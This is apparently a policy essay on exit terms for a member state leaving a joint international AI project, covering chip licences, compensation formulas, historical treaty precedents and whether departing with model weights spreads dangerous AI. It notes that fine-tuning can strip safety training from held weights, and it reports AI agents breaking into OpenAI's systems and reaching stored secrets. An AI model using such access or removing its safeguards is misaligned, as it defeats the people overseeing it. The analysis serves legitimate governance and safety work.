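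While B is still a member, licences can work in its favour. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses secure devices attached to AI chips that could check or enforce agreed rules. If each bloc of states could disable much of the others' compute, lagging states could press the leaders to slow down or share technology. A participant could not leave the agreement suddenly, because it could not change the rules on its chips by itself. It could leave gradually by making chips without the device, but no state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips at home. B may make no chips at all, so it would have to find a seller willing to supply unlocked ones.

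B could ask in advance for enough licences to cover the chips' useful life and store them at home. That would turn a revocable permission into something close to ownership. The secure devices might also allow a compromise over the weights. The paper describes an arrangement in which a state receives a model that it can run privately and that nobody can take back, but the state can't extract the weights or remove the safeguards. This would suit B if it wanted to use the joint model but not retrain it. However, the technology is still unproven, and B would be trusting hardware that it probably did not make.

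The third option is to put important data centres in neutral countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that the machines could then be confiscated or destroyed if the state that relied on them withdrew. This would protect the parties that stay. Bostrom also proposes foreign data centres, but to protect investors from the host government.

For B, a site in neutral state C is safer than one in A, provided that C's agreement with the members requires it to keep B's share running after B leaves. But C would gain leverage and could raise the rent. It could also give in if A threatened its trade. Moving 10,000 working chips out of C would also be much harder for B than collecting an encrypted file from an escrow agent.

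### Canada's robotic arm

The partners in the International Space Station still own the parts they built it from. Under the 1998 agreement, the schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), each partner controls the elements it registers. Partners that supply operating resources also receive a fixed share of the use of certain other elements, and they may barter or sell what they don't need. With a similar right, a member leaving an AI project could sell its reserved compute hours to another member.

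Owning part of the station does not give a partner ownership of the data others produce there. B should expect the same with chips, and negotiate separately for the models the project trains on them.

Any partner state may withdraw from the International Space Station on a year's notice, but Canada, which supplied the station's robotic arm, has special duties if it withdraws. *Article 28 Withdrawal* (1998), published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, requires Canada to ensure that the United States can keep using and operating the Canadian elements. Canada must quickly provide whatever the United States requests, including hardware, drawings, software, spares and test equipment. The two countries must also negotiate a withdrawal agreement. If the agreement transfers the elements that the programme needs to continue, the United States must give Canada "adequate compensation".

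The clause protects the partners who stay, above all the United States. It includes no matching duty if the United States leaves, although the United States leads the programme. In an AI project, B should ask for a matching duty that applies if the host withdraws.

The comparison with chips is also weak because the station has only one such arm, which its partners could not quickly replace. Unless there is a severe shortage, A can buy more chips to replace B's, and would lose only ten days on a run like Astra's in the meantime. B could also use its chips in any suitable building, while the arm would be of little use to Canada on the ground. A duty to hand over equipment for compensation therefore makes sense for things the project cannot run without, such as a power station or specialised networking that B supplied, but B has a good case for taking ordinary chips home.

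### Ukraine's inherited warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads. It had custody of them, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine also had missile factories and skilled engineers, and might eventually have gained control of the weapons, but it would have faced strong pressure from Russia and the United States.

Ukraine gave up the warheads instead. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia for dismantling, and Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the warheads' uranium. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine assurances that they would respect its independence and borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine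 in 2022.

So Ukraine received compensation for weapons it could not fire. B might likewise receive compensation for chips it holds but cannot run because the other members control the licences. The fuel was the more dependable part of Ukraine's compensation, because Russia had to deliver it while Ukraine was still handing over its warheads. The assurances were supposed to last indefinitely, but the memorandum provided no way to enforce them. B should be wary of giving up its chips for a promise of future access to A's models.

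Unlocked chips, by contrast, are general-purpose machines that B could use as soon as it plugged them in. B could also sell them openly, which Ukraine could not have done with a warhead. Russia and the United States badly wanted the weapons out of Ukraine, but A would have no such reason to pay for B's chips unless it feared what B might train on them.

Delay would also weaken B's position more than it weakened Ukraine's. Ukraine bargained for two years, and its warheads were still worth removing at the end. If B bargained for as long over a tenth of today's largest cluster, that hardware would by then equal less than 1% of the largest cluster in operation.

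## When could money replace weights and compute?

Money is easier to hand over than weights or chips. It needs no export licence, data centre or engineers, and A can pay it without giving a former partner a copy of its best model. A promised payment also gets B a better deal on costs than a promised copy of equal value. But the members have to agree on a price, or at least on a way to set one, and B has to find someone willing to sell it what it needs.

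### Five prices for the same share

Suppose the joint AI project has cost $100 billion over three years, and B leaves after paying $10 billion of that. The amount A owes B depends on how the treaty defines B's share.

The simplest term is a refund of contributions. B gets its $10 billion back, or about $11.6 billion if it paid everything at the start and the treaty adds 5% interest a year. Both sides have records of the payments, so they have little to dispute. But the refund doesn't reflect what the project is now worth. A keeps the whole gain if the project now leads the world, and absorbs B's part of the loss if it has failed.

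Book value is the value of the project's assets in its accounts, minus its debts. Suppose $60 billion went on chips and buildings at the start, and the other $40 billion on salaries and electricity, which accountants treat as spent. If they write off the chips and buildings evenly over five years, $24 billion is left after three years, and B's tenth is $2.4 billion. The weights, which the project exists to produce, might not appear in the accounts.

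A share of market value is based on what a buyer would pay for the project. If investors would pay $500 billion, B's tenth is worth $50 billion. In practice, the gap between contributions and market value can be even wider. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's stake, acquired for $13 billion, was valued at about $135 billion.

The treaty could instead make A pay the cost of rebuilding a national programme. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster's hardware will cost $20.6 billion. Staff, power and data would add about $9 billion, so B would need about $30 billion. Of all the methods, this one comes closest to addressing B's actual problem. A would object that B never had a frontier programme, so A would be paying for something better than B gave up. They might settle on the updated cost of the lagging programme that B closed.

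Finally, B could take nothing when it leaves and keep its equity, meaning its ownership share and the profits that go with it. If the project later issued new shares to raise money and B bought none, its 10% might shrink to 5%. The 5% stake would be worth $100 billion if the project's value grew to $2 trillion, and nothing if the project collapsed.

| Method | What B gets for its $10 billion |
|---|---|
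| Book value | $2.4 billion |
| Refund without interest | $10 billion |
| Cost of rebuilding | about $30 billion |
| Share of market value | $50 billion |
| Equity kept after leaving | Between nothing and $100 billion, years later |

The largest immediate payment is about twenty times the smallest. B might ask for a refund or market value, whichever is higher at the time, but A should be careful about agreeing. If the project were worth only $20 billion, B's tenth would be worth $2 billion, but A would still owe it $10 billion. A would in effect be insuring B against the project's failure, and would have to pay when it could least afford to.

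### Appraisers and shotgun clauses

A bookkeeper can calculate a refund, but for market value the members could appoint an independent appraiser. The appraiser would need the valuation date and access to the project's unreleased models, and A might refuse that access on security grounds. If the agreement promised only "adequate compensation", as the space-station agreement promises Canada, the appraiser would also have to choose the valuation method.

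Even a well-informed appraiser would have to guess what the project is worth. Suppose it will be worth $10 trillion if it achieves a decisive breakthrough and $100 billion if it doesn't. An appraiser who puts the chance of a breakthrough at 1% values the project at $199 billion, and one who puts it at 10% values it at $1.09 trillion. B's tenth is worth about $20 billion by the first estimate and $109 billion by the second, and both appraisers may be honest. B might also be leaving because it thinks the project is badly run, in which case it would have to argue that the project has good prospects to get a larger payout.

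Some arbitrators must choose one of the two figures that the parties submit. This discourages extreme claims, because the arbitrator is likely to choose the more reasonable figure, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how likely a breakthrough is.

A shotgun clause sets a price without an appraiser. One partner names a price for the whole business, and the other must either sell its share at that price or buy the first partner's share at the same price. If A names $500 billion, B can sell its 10% share for $50 billion or buy A's 90% for $450 billion. A price that is too low should tempt B to buy, so A has a reason to name a fair one.

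The reasoning can fail even when both partners can afford to buy. Suppose a data centre is worth 100 to A and 90 to B, and neither knows the other's figure. A hopes to buy cheaply and names a price of 85. B then buys at that price, so the data centre goes to the partner that values it less.

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) models partners who each know what an asset is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to the others. It proves that, if no partner owns too much, there is a procedure that always gives the asset to the partner that values it most. The procedure needs no outside subsidy, and every partner expects to do at least as well as by keeping its share. Ownership matters because a partner with nearly everything expects to sell, so it gains by exaggerating the asset's value, whereas a partner with half could end up buying or selling,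 so exaggerating may cost it money.

The largest share one partner can hold without preventing an efficient separation depends on how the partners' values are spread. If every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely, two partners can separate efficiently only if the squares of their shares add up to no more than two-thirds. Shares of 60% and 40% meet this condition, with a total of 0.52, but shares of 90% and 10% don't, with 0.82. The largest share one partner can hold is 79% with two partners and 82% with twenty. A project of ten equal members could therefore dissolve efficiently, but one in which A owned 90% could not.

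Cramton and colleagues describe an auction that separates partners efficiently whenever efficient separation is possible. Each partner submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder gets the asset, and each bidder pays their own bid minus the average of the others' bids. If three equal partners bid 60, 40 and 20, the first pays 30, the second pays nothing and the third receives 30. When the shares are unequal, side payments before the auction compensate the larger owners.

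This would suit a data centre better than a model. The theory assumes that only one partner can end up with the asset, but A and B can both keep the weights. It also assumes that the asset's value to one partner doesn't depend on what the other knows about it. A model's value to either partner depends largely on how capable it is, and A's engineers are likely to know more about that than B's finance ministry.

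*Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) models two partners who own a business that would be worth more under either of them alone, when only one of them knows its value. If the uninformed partner names a price under a shotgun clause, the other buys when the business is worth more than that price and sells when it is worth less. The uninformed partner does badly either way, so in the model it never uses the clause voluntarily. Instead, it makes an ordinary offer to buy or sell, which the other can refuse, so the two sometimes remain co-owners.

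Their laboratory experiment gave similar results. Each pair shared a business worth 150 or 400, plus another 100 if one partner took over. Uninformed partners made ordinary offers 84% of the time. The most common was to buy the other half for 105, which informed partners always refused if the business was worth 400. When the business was worth 400 and the uninformed partner made the offer, the pairs failed to separate 51% of the time. In a survey of American real-estate investment trusts, all 33 respondents had shotgun clauses in their agreements, and 82% said they rarely or never used them.

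B might therefore want a treaty that requires A, the better-informed side, to name the price. In the model, A would then name the business's full value if both partners could run it equally well. But if A is also better at running it, A gets the whole gain from separating, and B gets only what its share was worth before. Brooks and colleagues also warn about unequal finances. Suppose B owns 10% of a project worth $500 billion, and A names a price of $200 billion for the whole project. B should buy A's 90%, but it would have to raise $180 billion. If it can't, it must sell its $50 billion share for $20 billion.

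Leaving open who must name the price, as most contracts do, isn't a solution either. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, find that the outcomes are then unequal and inefficient.

An AI company could also get around such a clause by buying its partner, which a state cannot do. The brewers Carlsberg and Scottish & Newcastle jointly owned a Russian business under an agreement that included such a clause. Carlsberg instead joined Heineken in bidding for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle, which accepted in April 2008 after months of dispute.

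### What Intelsat, the World Bank and the IMF pay

International organisations mostly avoid these difficulties by writing a formula into their founding treaties. Of these organisations, Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network, is the most like a joint AI project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as one possible model. Intelsat's members invested capital and paid to use its satellites. In exchange, they got the service, a return on their investment and free access to inventions and technical data.

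Under Article XVI of the 1971 Intelsat agreement (United Nations, 1981), a member could leave on three months' notice. It lost its votes as soon as its notice arrived. Unless Intelsat's board excused it, the member still had to contribute its share of the capital for contracts that Intelsat had already authorised, much as a member leaving ITER must keep paying for construction.

The companion Operating Agreement, which the Cypriot legal database CyLaw publishes in Greek, sets out the payment. Intelsat's board had three months after a member left to send it a statement. The payment was the leaver's investment share multiplied by Intelsat's value, based on the recorded cost of its assets minus depreciation and debts. Intelsat also repaid the capital the leaver had contributed to existing contracts. It could spread these payments over the period in which the other members recovered their own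 capital, at an interest rate the board set.

Under these terms, if the joint AI project had ordered a $50 billion data centre before B gave notice, B would have to pay $5 billion towards it. B would later get that back, along with $2.4 billion for its old stake. Recorded cost would miss most of an AI project's value, though it may be a fair guide to what a satellite is worth. If B disputed the board's figure after leaving, the dispute could go to arbitration only if both sides agreed.

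The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* (2012) let a government leave on the day its written notice arrives. The Bank must buy back the government's shares at their book value that day. It pays nothing for at least six months, and it may withhold the money for as long as the government, its central bank or its agencies owe the Bank anything. If loans outstanding on the day the government left later lose more than the Bank had set aside, the former member must return part of the price.

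An AI project could copy this last rule for harm done by its models. If the project released a model while B was a member and the model caused expensive damage two years later, B would repay a tenth of the cost. Letting A withhold money for debts would be more dangerous for B, since A could invent a debt. B would want this limited to debts that B had acknowledged or a tribunal had confirmed.

The International Monetary Fund also allows immediate exit. It returns the member's quota (the capital it subscribed) minus what the member owes. If the two sides have not agreed on other terms, it likewise waits at least six months before paying. Disagreements go to arbitration under Article XXIX(c) of its Articles. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the President of the International Court of Justice appoints an umpire unless the parties agree otherwise. B would be safer with this procedure than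 with Intelsat's, because A could not block the hearing.

Leaving one organisation can also mean leaving another. A state that leaves the IMF automatically leaves the World Bank three months later, unless members with three-quarters of the votes let it stay. If B's supply of chips or its place in a safety treaty depended on belonging to the AI project, B could lose much more by leaving than any payment for its shares would cover.

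### Britain's three settlements with the EU

Britain left the European Union in January 2020 after nearly half a century of membership. The EU's treaties had an exit clause, Article 50, but no formula for dividing what the members had built together, so the two sides negotiated over each asset separately.

Britain held about 16% of the capital of the European Investment Bank, which lends for public projects. It had paid in €3.5 billion and promised another €35.7 billion if the bank needed it. Under the Withdrawal Agreement, the bank returns the €3.5 billion in twelve annual instalments, without interest. At an interest rate of 3%, those payments are worth only about €3 billion at the start. Britain also remained liable to help cover losses on loans made while it was a member.

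When Britain left the European Investment Bank, it was refunded the capital it had paid in but got no share of the bank's accumulated profits. A House of Lords committee put Britain's share of those profits at €7.6 billion. Including them would have brought the payment to about €11 billion, roughly three times the refund. Because the negotiators chose a refund, nobody had to value the bank.

Euratom formally owned the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civil programmes, while the companies and agencies that held the material had the right to use it. When the Brexit transition period ended in December 2020, Euratom gave up its title to the material in Britain. Britain also took over Euratom's inspection equipment at British sites and agreed to reimburse the EU for the equipment's value in the EU's accounts.

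This was a tidy solution because the material was already in Britain, which would have kept using and guarding it whatever the legal outcome. Britain still had to create its own inspection system and sign new nuclear agreements with countries such as the United States and Canada.

Britain did worst over Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Anyone may use Galileo's open signal, but a separate encrypted signal is for governments and armed forces. British companies had helped build the system, and the government estimated that Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion. Once Britain had left, EU security rules that it had helped write barred it from the most sensitive work and gave it no automatic right to the encrypted signal.

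British ministers threatened to ask for the UK's money back from Galileo, but the Withdrawal Agreement gave the UK no refund. In 2018 the government began studying a British system, which it expected to cost between £3 billion and £5 billion. A full refund would have covered only 24% to 40% of that cost. The government dropped the idea in 2020.

B's position is more like Britain's over Galileo than Britain's over plutonium, because the asset is located elsewhere and the remaining members treat access to it as a security matter. What Britain received for each asset depended much more on who already controlled it than on how much Britain had paid.

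### Iran and the Eurodif plant

Several European states set up the company Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant in southern France for use in power stations. Sweden soon dropped out and Iran took its place. Iran bought 40% of a joint company with France that held 25% of Eurodif, so Iran indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion for the plant, and another $180 million in 1977, in return for the right to buy a tenth of the plant's output.

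After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear plans and wanted the loan back. France did not repay it, and years of litigation followed. In 1982, President Mitterrand's government also refused to give Iran any of the uranium. Iran was still a shareholder, but the plant was in France and the uranium could contribute to a bomb.

France repaid Iran $330 million in November 1986 and the same amount in 1987, while pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon were holding French hostages. The two governments reached a final settlement in 1991. Iran received about $1.6 billion in total and kept its indirect shareholding, but it received no enriched uranium.

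The total was larger than the original loans. But by 1991 American prices were about two and a half times their 1975 level, so Iran recovered considerably less in real terms than it had lent. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason for enriching uranium at home.

Eurodif is an extreme case, since few partners in an AI project would go through a revolution and a hostage crisis. But it shows that a host can refuse to deliver the product for security reasons and also keep the money for more than a decade. A clause that gave B cash instead of the weights whenever A's government judged delivery too dangerous would therefore protect B only if A had to pay promptly.

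### What B can buy with the money

Money is a good replacement for weights and compute whenever a seller independent of A offers something close to what B has lost. If B joined the project to get cheap AI for its hospitals and tax offices, for example, money may be enough. B could buy access from another company on the day it left, and a $10 billion refund would pay for a lot of access.

B may have joined because it did not want to rely on such sellers. If so, a payment would leave it dependent on them again. The American order of June 2026 cut off foreign customers of Anthropic's models regardless of how much they were willing to pay.

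Money also can't make up for the time B would lose. Even with $30 billion, B would need about fifteen months to build a large data centre and train a model. At the pace that METR measured, frontier models would by then handle tasks eighteen times as long as those they could handle on the day B left. A larger payment would not help much, because it would do little to speed up construction. It might let B hire better people or rent an existing cluster, if any owner would agree.

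B might also never receive the money. Forethought lists as an open question whether anyone could enforce members' commitments if one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage. Under a market-value clause, A would owe B the most if it gained such an advantage, which is also when B and the courts would be least able to make A pay.

A might pay anyway. If AI had made A enormously rich, $50 billion would be a small price for a reputation for keeping its word. But B would be relying on A's goodwill, and if B were sure of that, it would not have needed an exit right.

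B could rely on it less by asking A to deposit money in a neutral country at the start. A fixed $10 billion refund would be fairly easy to secure this way. Securing a $50 billion market share would tie up half as much money as the whole project had cost, and nobody would know in advance whether $50 billion was the right amount. B may therefore have to choose between a small secured sum and a larger one that A might not pay.

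### Keeping a stake instead

If B keeps its equity when it leaves, the two governments don't have to agree on how likely a breakthrough is, because B simply receives a tenth of any later profits.

Intelsat's owners eventually got a market price in a similar way. When the organisation became a private company in 2001, its investors received shares, and private-equity firms bought the company in 2005 for about $3 billion. The investors all sold at the same price per share, so no committee had to value each investor's stake.

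Because A would run the company, it could reduce what B receives. A could sell the model's services to its own ministries at cost. If that cut annual profit from $100 billion to $20 billion, B would get $2 billion instead of $10 billion, and A's taxpayers would gain the difference. A could also issue new shares cheaply to its friends. B would want the right to inspect the accounts, to buy enough new shares to keep its 10%, and to challenge deals between the project and A's government. A share of revenue, like the one OpenAI pays Microsoft, would protect B if A inflated the project's costs, but not if A sold services cheaply to itself.

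A also has reason to worry that B might start a rival project while collecting profits from this one, and use its right to see the accounts to learn about A's plans. The treaty could suspend some of that access if B began to compete. If B left because it thought the project was dangerous, it would still profit from the work it had objected to, which might make its objections less forceful.

Bostrom argues that shares are at least a familiar kind of promise, because property law and investors' rights are older and better tested than any new scheme for governing AI. But he thinks AGI companies may be more exposed to expropriation than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for the loss of their jobs. A foreign government that had left the project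 would be an especially easy target for expropriation.

Bostrom also considers a future in which AI creates wealth on an astronomical scale. Even a very small stake could then pay for almost anything its owner wanted, and the difference between 10% and 5% would hardly matter. He notes an exception for goals that depend on having more than somebody else. Military security is partly such a goal for a state, and a state that accepted a tenth of the profits would leave A with the other nine-tenths and the model.

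## Would leaving with weights spread dangerous models?

The main safety objection to letting a departing partner take the weights is proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capability to more holders. If B leaves with a copy, one more government holds a frontier model outside the project's rules. A doesn't have to worry about where its best model goes if it pays B in cash instead.

The harm could happen in three ways. B could misuse the model, pass it on to someone else, or have it stolen because B guards it less well than A does.

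### Misuse and passing on

While B is a member and uses the model over A's network, the project's engineers can monitor what B's ministries do with it, block some requests and close accounts. They lose these controls once B runs its own copy. B's intelligence service could then use the model to break into a neighbour's power grid or to watch B's own citizens, and A might never find out.

B has the most reason to pass the model on just after it leaves. It needs new partners and more chips, and for a few months its model may be better than any those partners can download. If B means to trade a copy for chips or military protection, it should do so before open models catch up. But after the first such deal, the buyer would have the model too, and B couldn't control what the buyer did with it.

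Safeguards inside the model would probably not prevent this. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can often train that refusal out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small amount of further training can undo safety training, and that methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge tend to hide it instead. The framework, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, discusses models that anyone may download, but the technical problem is the same for a copy in B's hands. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent open models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that safeguards hardly hindered it.

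B could also weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that training on harmless data can weaken them, so a health ministry that adapted the copy to medical records might make it less safe without noticing. If A later found a dangerous flaw, it could fix its own version but couldn't make B install the fix.

Most criminals lack the expertise and the large amount of computing power needed to alter a frontier model. But one capable group can alter a model and pass it to people who couldn't have done so themselves.

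The most durable defence seems to be leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, says this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though the model may lose some useful abilities. This defence also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information when running the model. The members would have to choose it before training began, perhaps long before any of them thought of leaving.

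### Theft from a less secure holder

Suppose each holder of the weights has a chance p of losing them to a thief in a given year, and that each holder's luck is independent of the others'. One holder avoids a theft with probability 1 − p, and all n holders avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, the yearly risk is 5% with one holder, 19% with four and 37% with nine. There would be nine holders if eight members each left A with a copy, or if all nine founders held usable copies from the start. A single departure raises the number of holders from one to two, and the yearly risk from 5% to just under 10%.

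Holders are unlikely to be equally careful. If A has a 2% chance of losing the weights and B has a 15% chance, the chance that at least one of them does is about 17%, and most of that risk comes from B.

Thefts are also not independent. If every holder runs the model on the same software, one flaw could expose them all. In the extreme case where either all nine lose the weights or none does, the chance of a theft is 5%, not 37%. But attackers choose their targets, which raises the risk. A spy agency facing nine sites can put all its effort into the worst defended, so adding holders can raise p for the weakest one. Nine well-defended holders could be safer than two if one of the two is careless.

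Nobody knows the value of p. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a successful thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. The report warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts protection against such attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

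A government may have some advantages over a company in guarding weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, private developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. B's intelligence service would also have classified information about threats that a company lacks. But B might have little experience guarding a model, and even the leading developers struggle. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that AI agents penetrated OpenAI's own systems in 2026 and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

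B would mostly be running its copy of the model, and a model is harder to protect while it is being run than while it is being trained. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, says that training tends to happen on tightly controlled clusters, while developers often run finished models on rented chips and in shared data centres. B might have to do the same.

### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

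The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar problem. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections, and in return they may acquire civilian nuclear technology. A member could therefore build up nuclear material and skills legally and then leave.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave if it explains its reasons and gives three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The article has no rule about the reactors and fuel that the state acquired as a member. The standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as membership does, so a state that leaves the treaty can also end the inspections.

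North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after inspectors had asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the notice in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, just after expelling the inspectors, it announced its withdrawal again and argued that only one day of the notice period remained because it had served the rest in 1993. It then extracted plutonium from spent fuel that the inspectors had kept under seal, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

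A joint AI project could avoid the dispute over notice by requiring a member that suspends its withdrawal to start the notice period again. A state that ignored the rules would be harder to deal with. In 2009 the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal immediately, according to the *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*. North Korea refused. The *Editorial Preface* (2026) to a briefing book on the treaty still counts it among the 191 parties. In May 2026, 86 parties and the European Union endorsed another joint statement about North Korea's nuclear programme, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the papers for that year's review conference.

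### Taking back what a leaver gained

After North Korea's exit, other states looked for ways to stop a leaver from keeping the benefits of membership. Resolution 1887, printed in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009), encouraged suppliers to put two conditions in their nuclear export contracts. If the buyer ended its inspection agreement, the supplier could demand its material and equipment back, along with any weapons-usable material the buyer had made with them. Inspections of whatever remained would also continue. The resolution only encouraged suppliers to add these conditions, so the duties depend on each contract.

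The Vienna Group of Ten, which includes Australia and Canada, proposed a broader rule in a 2024 working paper for the United Nations. After a state left the treaty, everything it had acquired or developed for peaceful purposes as a member, including technology, would remain under inspection and restricted to peaceful uses. The treaty's 2026 review conference might have endorsed something similar, but it ended without an agreed final document, as the previous two had, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026).

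A joint AI project could copy the part of Resolution 1887 that covers products made with the supplied equipment. Without such a rule, B could return the original weights but keep a model it had adapted from them or trained on their outputs.

However, a duty to return weights would do much less than a duty to return uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the amount with their records, and once it has left the country, nobody there can put it in a bomb. B could return every drive A had given it and keep a perfect copy somewhere else. Inspectors could confirm that the declared copy was gone, but not that no other copy existed. For the same reason, a right to take back the weights if B broke its promises would be nearly useless once B had decided to break them.

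Chips are more like uranium in this respect. A could ask B to return the chips or let inspectors count them, which would limit what B could do with a hidden copy of the weights. But B might need only a few chips to use the copy, and could send it to someone who had more.

### The designs that left Urenco

Urenco is a closer comparison because it lost control of information rather than material. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together using centrifuges. Two years later Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. His work, which included translating German technical documents, gave him access to centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts.

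Khan went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and collapsed after a shipment to Libya was seized in October 2003. In 1983, a Dutch court had convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

No member had left Urenco when a man took its designs through a contractor with weaker security and passed them on. A rule against leaving with weights would not prevent a similar theft from a joint AI project. Limiting how many sites, contractors and staff can access the weights would do more good.

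Even with Khan's designs, Pakistan also needed special metals, precision parts and years of work before it could enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and Western governments had opportunities to block its orders. A thief with model weights has a finished product and mainly needs chips to run it, so governments would have fewer chances and much less time to intervene.

### How much does one more copy add?

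The danger from B's copy depends on what people could obtain without it. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing B's. Tse and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier vary with the test. AISI found that the best recent open models roughly matched frontier models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and four months for overall capability in May. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, put the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to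 six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune models to tests they can see.

The table gives the chance that a thief gets the model before open models match it, assuming a 5% chance per year that the model is stolen from each holder, spread evenly over the year, and that the copy is at the frontier when B leaves.

| Time until open models catch up | One holder | Two holders | Four holders | Nine holders |
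|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| 7 months | 3% | 6% | 11% | 24% |
| 10 months | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| 12 months | 5% | 10% | 19% | 37% |

With a seven-month gap, one departure raises the chance of a useful theft from 3% to 6%. A rival state that was a few months behind would gain at most those few months. A criminal group might gain more, but open models can already do a good deal of harm. Epoch AI reports that one of them, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates.

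Even so, a few months can matter. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has similar capabilities without the same safeguards. A leaked copy would shorten that time. The gap may also widen after a sudden advance. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model that was about to become open, was well below the newest frontier models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

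Open models might also stop catching up in the most dangerous fields. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers suspend the release of any model that crosses certain red lines, such as in its ability to help with biological weapons. If open developers follow that advice, no open model will match B's copy in those fields, and the copy could stay dangerous long after it has lost most of its commercial value.

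### No copies, or a few?

Scher and colleagues take the strictest view, that a state leaving their treaty should keep no capacity for dangerous AI. They believe superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and expect AI to speed up the research leading to it. On that view, even a copy with a short lead could do harm if B used it to build something better.

Their rule makes most sense when everyone else has stopped training stronger models, as the treaty's remaining members would have. In a joint project, A would presumably continue after B left, so denying B a copy of the weights would remove one source of danger but leave a larger one in A's data centre.

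Others worry more about too few people controlling the technology. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of open models is that they spread the ability to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and companies. In a joint project, if A alone held the strongest model, it could dictate terms to its former partners, or its leaders could use the model to hold on to power at home. Hastings-Woodhouse lists both weight theft and an internal power grab among the emergencies that a project run by the American government should plan for. Keeping all the weights in one guarded building makes theft harder but could make a power grab easier.

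This is a good argument for a few well-guarded copies but a weaker one for many. Going from one holder to three would end A's monopoly, but adding six more would provide less extra protection against domination and, on the earlier assumptions, raise the yearly chance of a theft from 14% to 37%. The best choice also depends on what the model can do. If a single reckless holder could start a pandemic with it, each new holder is a serious risk. If its main use is economic or military advantage, leaving it with one government may be worse than sharing it.

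A copy of the weights soon becomes outdated, which weakens both the argument for spreading power and the argument against it. B's copy would be a real counterweight to A only if A tried to exploit its monopoly soon after the split, or if development slowed everywhere. A slowdown would also keep the copy dangerous for longer.

A right to take weights could reduce the spread of dangerous models if it persuaded more states to join. A government that expects to be trapped in the project may stay out, build its own model and perhaps publish it. We have no good evidence of how many governments such a right would sway, but a full account of proliferation has to include models non-members would build.

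### Older models, narrower models and hosted access

Members could also agree on something between a full copy and nothing, such as an older version of the model. If open models had nearly matched that version, letting B take it would add little danger, but it would also be worth little to B.

A narrower model could be more useful. B's hospitals and tax offices don't need a model that can help modify a virus. Since A can't reliably remove that knowledge from the existing model, it would have to train another one on filtered data, which could be expensive. It might be cheaper to let B train a small model on the joint model's answers, leaving out answers on dangerous subjects. The members could prepare such a model in advance for anyone who left.

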